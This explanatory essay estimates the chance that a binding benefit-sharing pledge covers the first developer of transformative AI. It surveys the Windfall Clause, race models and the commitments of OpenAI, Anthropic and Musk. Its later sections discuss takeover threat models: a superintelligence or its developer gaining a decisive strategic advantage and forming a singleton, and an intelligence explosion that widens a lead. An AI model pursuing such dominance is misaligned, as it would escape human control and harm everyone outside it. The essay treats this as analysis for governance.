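# How likely is it that the first developer of transformative AI will have made no promise to share the gains?

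## Promises to share the gains from advanced AI, and why the winner's identity matters

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows who will build it first. Whoever does may gain unprecedented wealth and power, so some researchers have urged AI developers to make a benefit-sharing pledge, which is a promise made in advance to give others part of the gains. Some developers have made one and others have not. A pledge binds only the developer that made it, so its value to everyone else depends on whether that developer is the first to build transformative AI.

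### What "transformative" means

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in several ways. It might do, unaided, all the work that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that accounted for more than half of all wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or the AI might itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous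 weapons.

All of these concern AI's effect on the world, regardless of whether it resembles a human mind. A system that sped up one decisive branch of science could be transformative even if it failed at things any child can do. The term is therefore broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

People tend to read the definition of transformative AI as more modest than it is, which Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blames on loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He compares six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and on those measures the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any brought about by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. But *The Transformative Potential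 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that Karnofsky's examples do not settle when an advance in AI would amount to change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A contract needs a clearer trigger, and the best-developed pledge uses a sum of money.

### Why agree before anyone knows who will win

The same reasoning applies to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house.

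Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to two great powers, each with an even chance of coming to dominate the world through AI. The winner would end up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1, but they could agree beforehand to take 5,000 each. The gamble gives each side almost exactly the same number of units on average as the deal. But each side might value its resources on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning then scores 4 and losing scores 0. An even chance of each scores 2, the same as holding 100 units for certain, which is a fiftieth of what the deal guarantees.

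All of the gain from the deal comes from the assumption that each additional unit matters less than the one before, so a party that valued every unit equally would have no reason to prefer the deal. A company whose shareholders also own stakes in its rivals may not be as averse to losing as a state is.

Whether a side prefers an even split also depends on its odds of winning. On the same scale, a side with probability p of winning values the gamble at 4p and the even split at about 3.7, so it prefers the gamble if it thinks its chances are above roughly 92%. Even then, both sides would prefer some split with a smaller share for the weaker side to the gamble. Once one side has won, though, it gains nothing by giving up any share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about the United States and China, arguing that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth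 more to a country than a 20% chance of everything, but only while the outcome is uncertain.

A drawback of agreeing early is that people sign before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, but most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. Capping the fraction of future resources that anyone may commit would limit the damage. So would agreeing on a date for review, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty did by allowing its signatories a review after thirty years.

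Safety gives developers a different motive to share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a sharing pledge to an existing mathematical model of a race between AI firms. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety makes a firm slower, the fastest firm wins, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by its "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is how bad the firm would find a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which lowers the firm's effective enmity.

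In an illustrative case with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner chooses a safety of 0.5, which means an even chance of catastrophe. If every firm pledges half of the prize to good causes, the formulas give a safety of 0.8. This assumes that each firm regards money spent on those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, which is how the model represents a firm valuing donations less than its own profits. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64, even though it gives half the prize away.

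Bova and colleagues find that firms often still gain from joining an agreement after a leader has emerged. Despite appearances, this is consistent with the claim that the chance to agree closes early, because the leader in their model still faces the risk of a disaster and wants its rivals to stop racing. A developer that already has a working, safe system lacks that reason to agree.

To reassure firms that they will not be the only ones to pay, Bova and colleagues let the pledge take effect only if all competitors have signed. But under such a clause, a single hold-out, or a newcomer nobody thought to invite, releases everyone else from the pledge.

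### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the most detailed pledge of this sort in *The Windfall Clause*, while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. An AI firm would sign a binding contract to donate a rising share of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) say the contract should be in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of such profits.

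The 2020 definition of a "firm" covers universities and even nations, but the contract is meant for private companies, which its designers saw as the leaders in AI. The other party is a "distributor", which receives the money and spends it for the benefit of humanity. How the distributor would choose what to fund is mostly unsettled.

A firm's payment depends on its annual profit before income tax as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the schedule below as an illustration and expect that the ideal one might look quite different. The two right-hand columns apply it to a firm with a profit of $3 trillion, or 2.5% of a $120 trillion world economy.

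| Profit as a share of world output | Rate owed on that slice | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1%–1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1%–10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| 10%–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$3,000 billion** | **$370.8 billion** |

The firm owes about 12.4% of its profit, or roughly $45 for every person alive. Nearly all of this comes from the third bracket. The firm would owe less than $11 billion on a profit of $1.2 trillion, exactly 1% of world output, but about $2.17 trillion on a profit of $12 trillion.

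These thresholds are high by past standards. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing firm to reach the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached the third.

Because the thresholds are so remote, signing looked inexpensive. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, that obligation has an expected cost today of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion.) In return, the firm might expect public goodwill, easier recruitment of researchers who care about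 sharing the gains, and less risk that a government taxes or seizes its assets.

The legal argument depends on the same low figure. Directors of an American company must act in its interest, but courts judge a donation by what the directors could reasonably expect when they committed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which cost a young company little when it grants them but may later be worth billions.

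For a firm near the front of the race, with a 20% chance of success rather than 1%, the expected cost of signing rises to about $13 billion, and succeeding sooner would make it much higher. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that if managers follow their duty to shareholders, a firm should become less willing to sign as its prospects of a windfall improve. The firms most likely to owe something are then the hardest to sign up. This may be the most serious weakness of a voluntary pledge, and it is a reason to press for signatures early.

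### If the winner never signed

The Windfall Clause binds only the developers that sign it. If a developer that hasn't signed reaches transformative AI first, it owes nothing under the clause, however many of its rivals have signed. The rivals would also pay little or nothing, because their promises depend on profits that the winner has taken. A government could still tax the winner, but governments spend taxes mostly on their own citizens, and O'Keefe and colleagues count worldwide distribution among the main advantages of their clause. People outside the winner's home country therefore have the most to lose if the winner hasn't signed.

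Signing could even make a firm that hasn't signed more likely to win. Investors who expect a signatory to give away a fifth of its profits above a certain level may prefer to fund a competitor that will keep that money. O'Keefe and colleagues treat this as a valid concern and suggest that signatories might pay in shares and give new investors a prior claim on the windfall. It is doubtful how much that helps, because if new investors don't bear the cost of the donation, earlier shareholders must, or the good causes receive less.

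A signatory might also try to move the profits to a company the contract doesn't bind. The clause can cover subsidiaries, and selling the AI to a company that isn't bound should not help, because the sale price counts as profit. But no wording can cover researchers who leave to found their own company.

The quantity to estimate is therefore the coverage probability, which is the chance that a benefit-sharing pledge binds whoever reaches transformative AI first, at the time they reach it. It depends on which developers and governments will still have a pledge in force then, and on how likely each of them is to be first. Counting signatures is a poor guide. If four developers out of five have signed, but the fifth is as likely to win as the other four together, the coverage probability is one half. The probability also depends on how long today's leaders will stay ahead, since a leader's pledge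 doesn't bind a newcomer that overtakes it.

Coverage is an upper limit on the probability that a pledge leads to payment, because a winner that has made a pledge might still not pay. It might break its promise, and a company earning several percent of world output would be hard to beat in court. It might also owe nothing, if competition kept its profits below the threshold while its technology transformed the economy.

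The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models. Work at the frontier needs so much compute that few organisations can afford to compete. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. A pledge by the developer of such a model does not bind other people who use it.

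As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, also train large models in the United States. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, make the best open-weight models.

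## Which developers and governments have committed themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk have all promised the public some share of the gains, but none of their promises is a Windfall Clause. A charitable foundation owns a large block of OpenAI's shares. Anthropic plans to put a smaller block of shares into a fund it will own, and Musk has promised American children shares in SpaceX. How many of these count as commitments depends on how strictly one defines a commitment.

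### Five tests and three standards

The strength of a promise depends partly on who makes it and what they will share. A founder's promise to give away a fortune does not bind the company, most of which may belong to other people. A fixed sum that looks generous today would be trivial beside the profits of transformative AI, whereas a block of shares grows in value with the company. A promise also needs a trigger, such as profits passing a set share of world output, or whoever made it can postpone it forever. Someone outside the company must be able to enforce it. If the board that made a pledge can also revoke it, it may do so once the pledge becomes expensive.

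These tests give three standards of commitment.

| Test | Strict: a binding windfall contract | Middle: equity dedicated to public benefit | Loose: a stated intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The company | Whoever holds the shares | Anyone, including a founder |
| What they share | A rising percentage of very large profits | A fraction of the company's value | Anything, even something unspecified |
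| What triggers it | Profits above a set share of world output | Nothing more, once the shares are set aside | Often nothing definite |
| Who can enforce it | The distributor, in court | The state, if a charity holds the shares; otherwise perhaps nobody | Nobody |
| Who can revoke it | Nobody, without the other party's consent | Whoever controls the holder, within the law | Whoever made it |

A stricter commitment mostly adds certainty and is not always larger. The firm in the earlier example, which earns $3 trillion in a $120 trillion world economy, owes about $371 billion under the Windfall Clause. A 5% shareholding, the size of Anthropic's planned fund, carries a claim on $150 billion of those profits before tax. A 26% shareholding, which OpenAI's foundation had in 2025, carries a claim on $780 billion. The 5% claim is larger than the payment under the clause until profits reach roughly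 $1.5 trillion a year, and the 26% claim is larger until they reach about $16 trillion, or 13% of world output.

### OpenAI

OpenAI used to have something close to a windfall contract. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit business that capped what investors and employees could earn. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, which in the Windfall Clause's terms is a 100% rate on everything over a threshold. However, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the size of the cap as not transparent.

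In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to release the business from the nonprofit's control. Opponents asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman dropped that part of the plan. OpenAI went ahead with the rest, and announced that October in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation held shares worth about $130 billion, roughly 26% of the company, and would receive more if the company's value reached a milestone.

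OpenAI's restructuring removed its profit cap. Suppose the cap had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total (an invented figure) and the company eventually produced $10 trillion for its owners. The nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, but its 26% stake brings it $2.6 trillion. The cap gives the nonprofit more whenever the total exceeds about 1.35 times what investors and employees may earn, and less below that. OpenAI therefore exchanged most of the nonprofit's gains in the extreme outcome, which benefit-sharing pledges are meant for, for a stake that also has value in ordinary outcomes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, accepts that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

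By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. That figure does not show what percentage the Foundation now holds. New investors reduce the percentage, while reaching the valuation milestone would increase it.

The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in exchange for letting the restructuring proceed. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can dismiss them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell important assets. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a Foundation committee can halt a model's release.

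These conditions let two state governments hold OpenAI to its structure. They protect the Foundation's control of the company, but none of them sets how much the Foundation must give away or how soon. Under one of them, the Foundation holds its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians, which seems inconsistent with a mission to benefit everybody.

So far the Foundation has given slowly. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks, but gave no timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of its stake. A private foundation would have to pay out 5%, or roughly $10 billion.

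Not For Private Gain also doubts that the Foundation is independent enough to hold the company to any commitment. As of September, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the Foundation had no chief executive. OpenAI had agreed to have a second director serving only the Foundation by late October 2026 but had not yet named one. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

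Taylor, who chairs both boards, calls the structure the industry's strongest example of mission-focused governance, and argues that the Foundation will have more to spend if the business does better. There is some evidence that the oversight works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had met no resistance.

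OpenAI meets the middle standard more clearly than any other developer. Its planned sale of shares to the public could weaken that position by diluting the Foundation's stake. So could its proposal that AI companies give the American government 5% of their equity, if OpenAI's portion came from the Foundation. In its charter, OpenAI still promises to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise might affect which developer builds AGI first, but it gives the public no claim on that developer's profits.

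### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares. Anthropic announced the plan on 18 October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, that the company was valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the 5% would have been worth nearly $50 billion. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to particular groups of people. It would not be allowed to use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

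Anthropic's main example of a problem for the fund to address is the disruption AI could cause in the labour market. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise wanted windfall money to go especially towards reducing harms from the AI that generated it.

As of 26 October, stockholders still had to approve the plan, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), and it is unclear whether they have done so since. If the plan goes to a general vote under the company's new charter, the founders can decide the outcome by themselves, because they jointly own a special share with 50.1% of that vote, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

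Anthropic's board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the shares to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. This formula can be read in two ways. If each step is a 50% rise on the previous step, a tenfold increase in value contains five full steps and could bring the fund to 15%. If each step is half of the baseline, the same increase contains eighteen steps and could bring the fund to 41%.

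A more serious weakness is that Anthropic would wholly own the fund, which would be a limited liability company. When a company moves 5% of its shares into its own subsidiary, its shareholders collectively still own everything they owned before. The public gains only when the fund distributes something, and Anthropic has not yet named anyone outside the company who could force it to. Delaware law lets stockholders, but not the intended beneficiaries, sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

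Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was closer to an intention for the future than to an act. A charitable foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, whereas a limited liability company has no such duty and discloses less. The company's tax advantage is also smaller, since Anthropic can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by courting public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

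Anthropic argues that the structure leaves room for different forms of giving. This argument has some force, because Mittendorf agrees that a limited liability company can make payments to individuals that an American charity could not. Anthropic has also promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Until it provides them, the critics are right about enforcement, whatever the company's motives.

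People inside Anthropic would also hold the power to revoke the plan, though not all of them profit from its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three through a special share. A board with a Trust-elected majority might resist shareholders who wanted the money back. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so the protection depends on their continued support.

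Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will serve the public good. Its proposed public benefit fund accounts for a quarter of that, and the rest consists of earlier pledges by the co-founders and employees, according to EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that all seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

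These promises are large, and they would grow with the company because most of the wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares. But they are promises by individuals. People who have not yet handed over their shares can change their minds, and someone who buys a founder's shares takes on none of the founder's obligations. The 20% figure fairly describes what people at Anthropic say they intend, but the company itself owes the public only about a quarter of that, even if the stockholders have approved the fund.

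### Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI

In October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its fund, Musk promised to give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027, as reported in The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, so these would indirectly be shares in an AI developer.

This is a loose commitment by the five tests. Musk made it in person, and the children could not enforce it in court. It also leaves out everyone outside the United States. But a share that a child had received would be more secure than a share in a fund that its donor controls, since Musk could not take it back. The danger would then be that recipients sold their shares for too little, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers.

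xAI's history is a reason not to rely on commitments that a company can cancel. The company became a benefit corporation in 2023, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it publicly, and according to the Future of Life Institute, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

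### The other developers, and governments

There is less evidence on the remaining developers. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) as for-profit companies, with none of the special arrangements it describes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its comparison does not include Microsoft or Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

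A company's legal form is weak evidence of whether it has made a pledge, because any company can sign a contract to give money away. But a firm that signed a Windfall Clause in secret would forgo goodwill, one of the main reasons to sign. Pollard and Grantham-Philips surveyed the industry's plans to share its wealth in October 2026. The corporate plans they described were OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and they also mentioned Musk's promise. The other developers have presumably made no binding commitment, though some may well have issued a vague statement of goodwill, which is much easier to do.

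In 2015 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan also promised to give away 99% of their shares in the company, then called Facebook, during their lives. They chose a limited liability company for the purpose, as Anthropic has now done. Like the promises of Anthropic's founders, theirs is personal and does not oblige the company.

A government's equivalent of a windfall contract would be a treaty or law requiring it to share the gains from AI with people abroad. Presumably, neither the United States nor China has accepted such a duty.

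### Whether firms would join a binding pledge, and stay in it

In theory, firms should be more willing to make binding pledges than this record suggests. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, a firm should join a shared pledge if it values the extra safety the pledge brings more than the money it gives up.

Whether a firm gains from a clause that gives away the entire prize depends partly on how it rates a donation to the good causes. The model's scale runs from 0 (as good as keeping the profit) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Bova and colleagues find that the firm gains if its rating is below 1 minus the payoff it would expect with no clause.

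In the standard case there are two firms, and each considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, a firm's expected payoff is about 0.58, so it should join if it is no higher than 0.42 on the scale. With five firms and all else equal, the expected payoff is 0.33 and the limit is 0.67. More firms make a close finish more likely, which leads them to cut more corners, and each firm is also less likely to win. The unregulated race is then worth so little that even a firm that strongly dislikes the good causes prefers the clause. Stronger enmity between the firms and a narrower spread of abilities also raise the limit, so firms should be most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous.

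Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms that join early will rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. Their own formulas show how much this depends on the size of the lead. One example is a leader at 0.4 on the scale that has committed to give away the whole prize.

- In a close race, it might have only an even chance of avoiding a disaster without the clause, for a payoff of 0.5. With the clause it can afford to be completely safe, and its payoff is 0.6. It stays in, though it would like to renegotiate. Its ideal pledge is 62.5% of the prize, which is just enough to secure full safety and gives it a payoff of 0.75.
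- With a bigger lead, it might have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster without the clause. Staying in is still worth 0.6, but leaving is now worth 0.9. The largest pledge it would accept is 25%.

A developer does best with no pledge if it is so far ahead that it can be fully safe without one. Its incentive to stay in a pledge therefore weakens as its lead grows, which is also when the public most needs the pledge to hold. The finding that firms rarely want to withdraw is reassuring about close races, but when one developer is far ahead, it matters more whether the contract allows that developer to leave.

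The model explains the existing pledges poorly. In the model, a firm benefits from signing because its rivals also sign and become more careful. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made its commitment conditional on anyone else's, so neither has obtained extra caution from its competitors in return. They must have had other reasons, such as conviction, pressure from regulators or, as Marcus suspects, a wish for public favour. A developer with none of these reasons has little cause to make a similar pledge.

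### The actors against the three standards

In the table, "presumed no" is a weaker claim than "no" because it is based on legal form and the absence of a known announcement.

| Actor | Binding windfall contract | Equity dedicated to public benefit | Stated intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No; it gave up its profit cap in 2025 | Yes; the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026 | Yes |
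| Anthropic | No | Planned; 5% of shares, with stockholder approval unconfirmed | Yes; the founders have also pledged 80% of their wealth |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Presumed no | Presumed no | Yes, from Musk, for American children only |
| Meta | Presumed no | Presumed no | From Zuckerberg personally, not the company |
| Google, Microsoft | Presumed no | Presumed no | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai | Presumed no | Presumed no | Unclear |
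| Governments of the United States and China | Presumed no | Presumed no | Unclear |

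## What it means to reach transformative AI first

Whether any of these commitments binds the winner depends on what counts as winning. The winner could be the developer that first builds transformative AI, first releases it, earns most of the profits, or gains control that no rival can undo. One developer might do all four, but many inventors have not earned most of the profits from their inventions. The British company EMI sold the first CT scanners in the early 1970s, lost the market to General Electric and other firms, and left the business within about ten years.

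### Building, releasing, profiting and controlling

A developer has built transformative AI once it has a working system that could pass one of Karnofsky's tests, even if nobody outside the company knows. It has released the system once outsiders can use it. Profit, which the Windfall Clause measures, may come years later. Lasting control means no rival can later overtake the leader or refuse its terms. The table applies these meanings to some hard cases.

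| | One developer builds in secret, a rival releases first | Two developers finish within weeks of each other | Rivals copy the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to build | The secret builder | Whichever finished first, perhaps by days | The inventor |
| First to release | The rival | Either | Usually the inventor |
| Earns the profits | Depends on how the builder used its system | Probably both | Mostly the copiers, or customers through low prices |
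| Holds lasting control | The secret builder, if anyone | Probably neither | Probably nobody |

A developer that built transformative AI in secret and used its head start for safety tests would lose the first customers to its rival. But if it had used the system to trade shares or design drugs, it might have earned a great deal without releasing anything. That profit would count under the Windfall Clause like any other.

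If two developers reach transformative AI at almost the same time, they will probably share the market, which reduces the total they owe. The firm in the earlier example owes about $371 billion on its profit of $3 trillion. Even if both had signed, two firms with profits of $1.5 trillion each would owe about $71 billion apiece, or $142 billion together.

If competitors copy the technology, the inventor and its imitators could each stay below the clause's threshold and owe nothing. The public might not mind, because such competition passes much of the gain to customers as low prices. People who lost their jobs to the technology would have more reason to complain.

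In estimating the probability that a promise to share the gains covers the first developer, "first" means first to build transformative AI, since a developer has little reason to make a new promise after that. The drawback of this definition is that the company that builds the system first may not be the one that earns the most from it, in which case its pledge can be binding and still pay out little.

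### Unreleased models and public rankings

Outsiders find it harder to tell who has built a system than who has released one. Public rankings compare models that anyone can test, but developers don't release some of their strongest models.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from an "internal frontier model" that the public could not yet use. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems and produced 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service OpenAI already sold, so the model's strength did not depend on using enormous amounts of computing on each problem.

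Later that month, two developers reached the same landmark almost together. On 16 October an internal Claude model found a fast method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The method refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that no such method exists. The model had no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which appeared on 27 October. OpenAI had announced a refutation by its own internal system the day before, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). OpenAI was therefore the first to announce, but Anthropic's model had found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, and it is unclear from the announcement dates when OpenAI's model found its own.

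Business can also affect when a developer announces a result. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on a Sunday in November. The company's stock market debut was days away, and he asked its chief executive about announcing the proof. He published it that Friday, the day after the shares began trading. It is unclear whether he used an unreleased model.

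*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same Friday, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Someone who judged the companies by their published mathematics might have put OpenAI ahead in early October and Anthropic ahead in late November, regardless of the progress each had made internally.

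These results show that rankings of public models miss important capabilities. The results don't identify which company leads overall, because the best model for proving theorems may not be the best at running a laboratory or a business.

A ranking based on public models and results can put the wrong developer first if the leader delays its releases by longer than its lead. Suppose one developer is two months ahead but waits four months before releasing each model, while its rival releases at once. The rival will appear to be two months ahead. A developer that neither releases models nor publishes results, such as a secret government laboratory, will not appear in the ranking at all.

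### When a small lead matters

A lead of a few months gives lasting control only if the leader can do something decisive before its rivals catch up. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls the necessary position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He argues that a machine far more intelligent than any human might gain such an advantage if it arrived months before its nearest competitor. It could then prevent competitors from emerging and establish a "singleton", a single power that nobody can challenge.

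The length of a lead matters less than how it compares with how fast AI improves. A three-week lead would leave one developer with the only AI far beyond human level if AI got there from human level in a few days, but a four-year lead might not if the same change took decades. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines "breakout time" as how long someone would need to control a superintelligence before their position became unassailable, so a lead shorter than that is not decisive.

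Bostrom tabulated when different countries acquired strategically important technologies to judge how long leads tend to be. The dates below are for four races from his table between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
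| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

Some of these lags depend on definitions. The Soviet bomb of 1953 drew most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union first tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. The American spaceflight of May 1961 did not reach orbit, and an American first orbited the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin. A stricter or looser test for transformative AI could likewise change the measured lead and, in a close race, which developer counts as first.

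Even the longest of these leads, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, did not bring world domination. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the monopoly as an opportunity to create a singleton, which Americans seriously discussed at the time. But as late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 atomic bombs and only slow aircraft to carry them. In a discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that the United States could have won by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The second argument is stronger, at least for the first years of the monopoly.

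Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that whoever holds a temporary lead is tempted to use it before it disappears. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while it still had the advantage. Whether a short lead becomes lasting control therefore depends partly on how ruthless the leader is.

A company would start from a much weaker position than the United States did in 1945. In the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times as productive, its output would still be smaller than the world's military spending. At 10,000 times, it would have only a modest fraction of the world economy. Christiano also thought that if a firm became economically dominant, a government would probably seize its assets before it could take over the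 world. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised the world.

Christiano's multiples were for a small project. A developer that spends $100 billion a year would only need to become 100 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion.

### How AI research by AI could widen a lead

AI could cause such a fast rise by taking over AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Shulman (2011) argued that during this acceleration, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, a rival only a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind.

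An explosion is not guaranteed, because improvements usually become harder to find. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* examines when such a feedback loop speeds up. In a simple version, the number of chips is fixed and better software lets them do proportionally more research. Progress then accelerates if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles software quality.

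Suppose that doubling the research makes the software four times as good, and that the software first doubles in quality in six months. The next three doublings take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If doubling the research improved the software by only 41%, the first three doublings would take 6, 12 and 24 months, and the explosion would not last.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research. The result depends on how much AI speeds up research at first, how quickly improvements become harder to find, and how far software is from its limits. They concluded that this would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but was less likely to compress more than ten.

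The limits are the least certain part. One of the two said, in reply to a comment, that he had estimated them by asking various people how much room for improvement they thought there was. He accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than in the model, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The three-year forecast is therefore best treated as an informed guess.

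The effect of a speed-up on a lead depends on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose a follower is four months behind, and for one year the leader progresses at three times the follower's ordinary pace. The leader makes 36 months of ordinary progress while the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from four months to 28. The follower would then need 28 months at its ordinary pace to reach the leader's current level.

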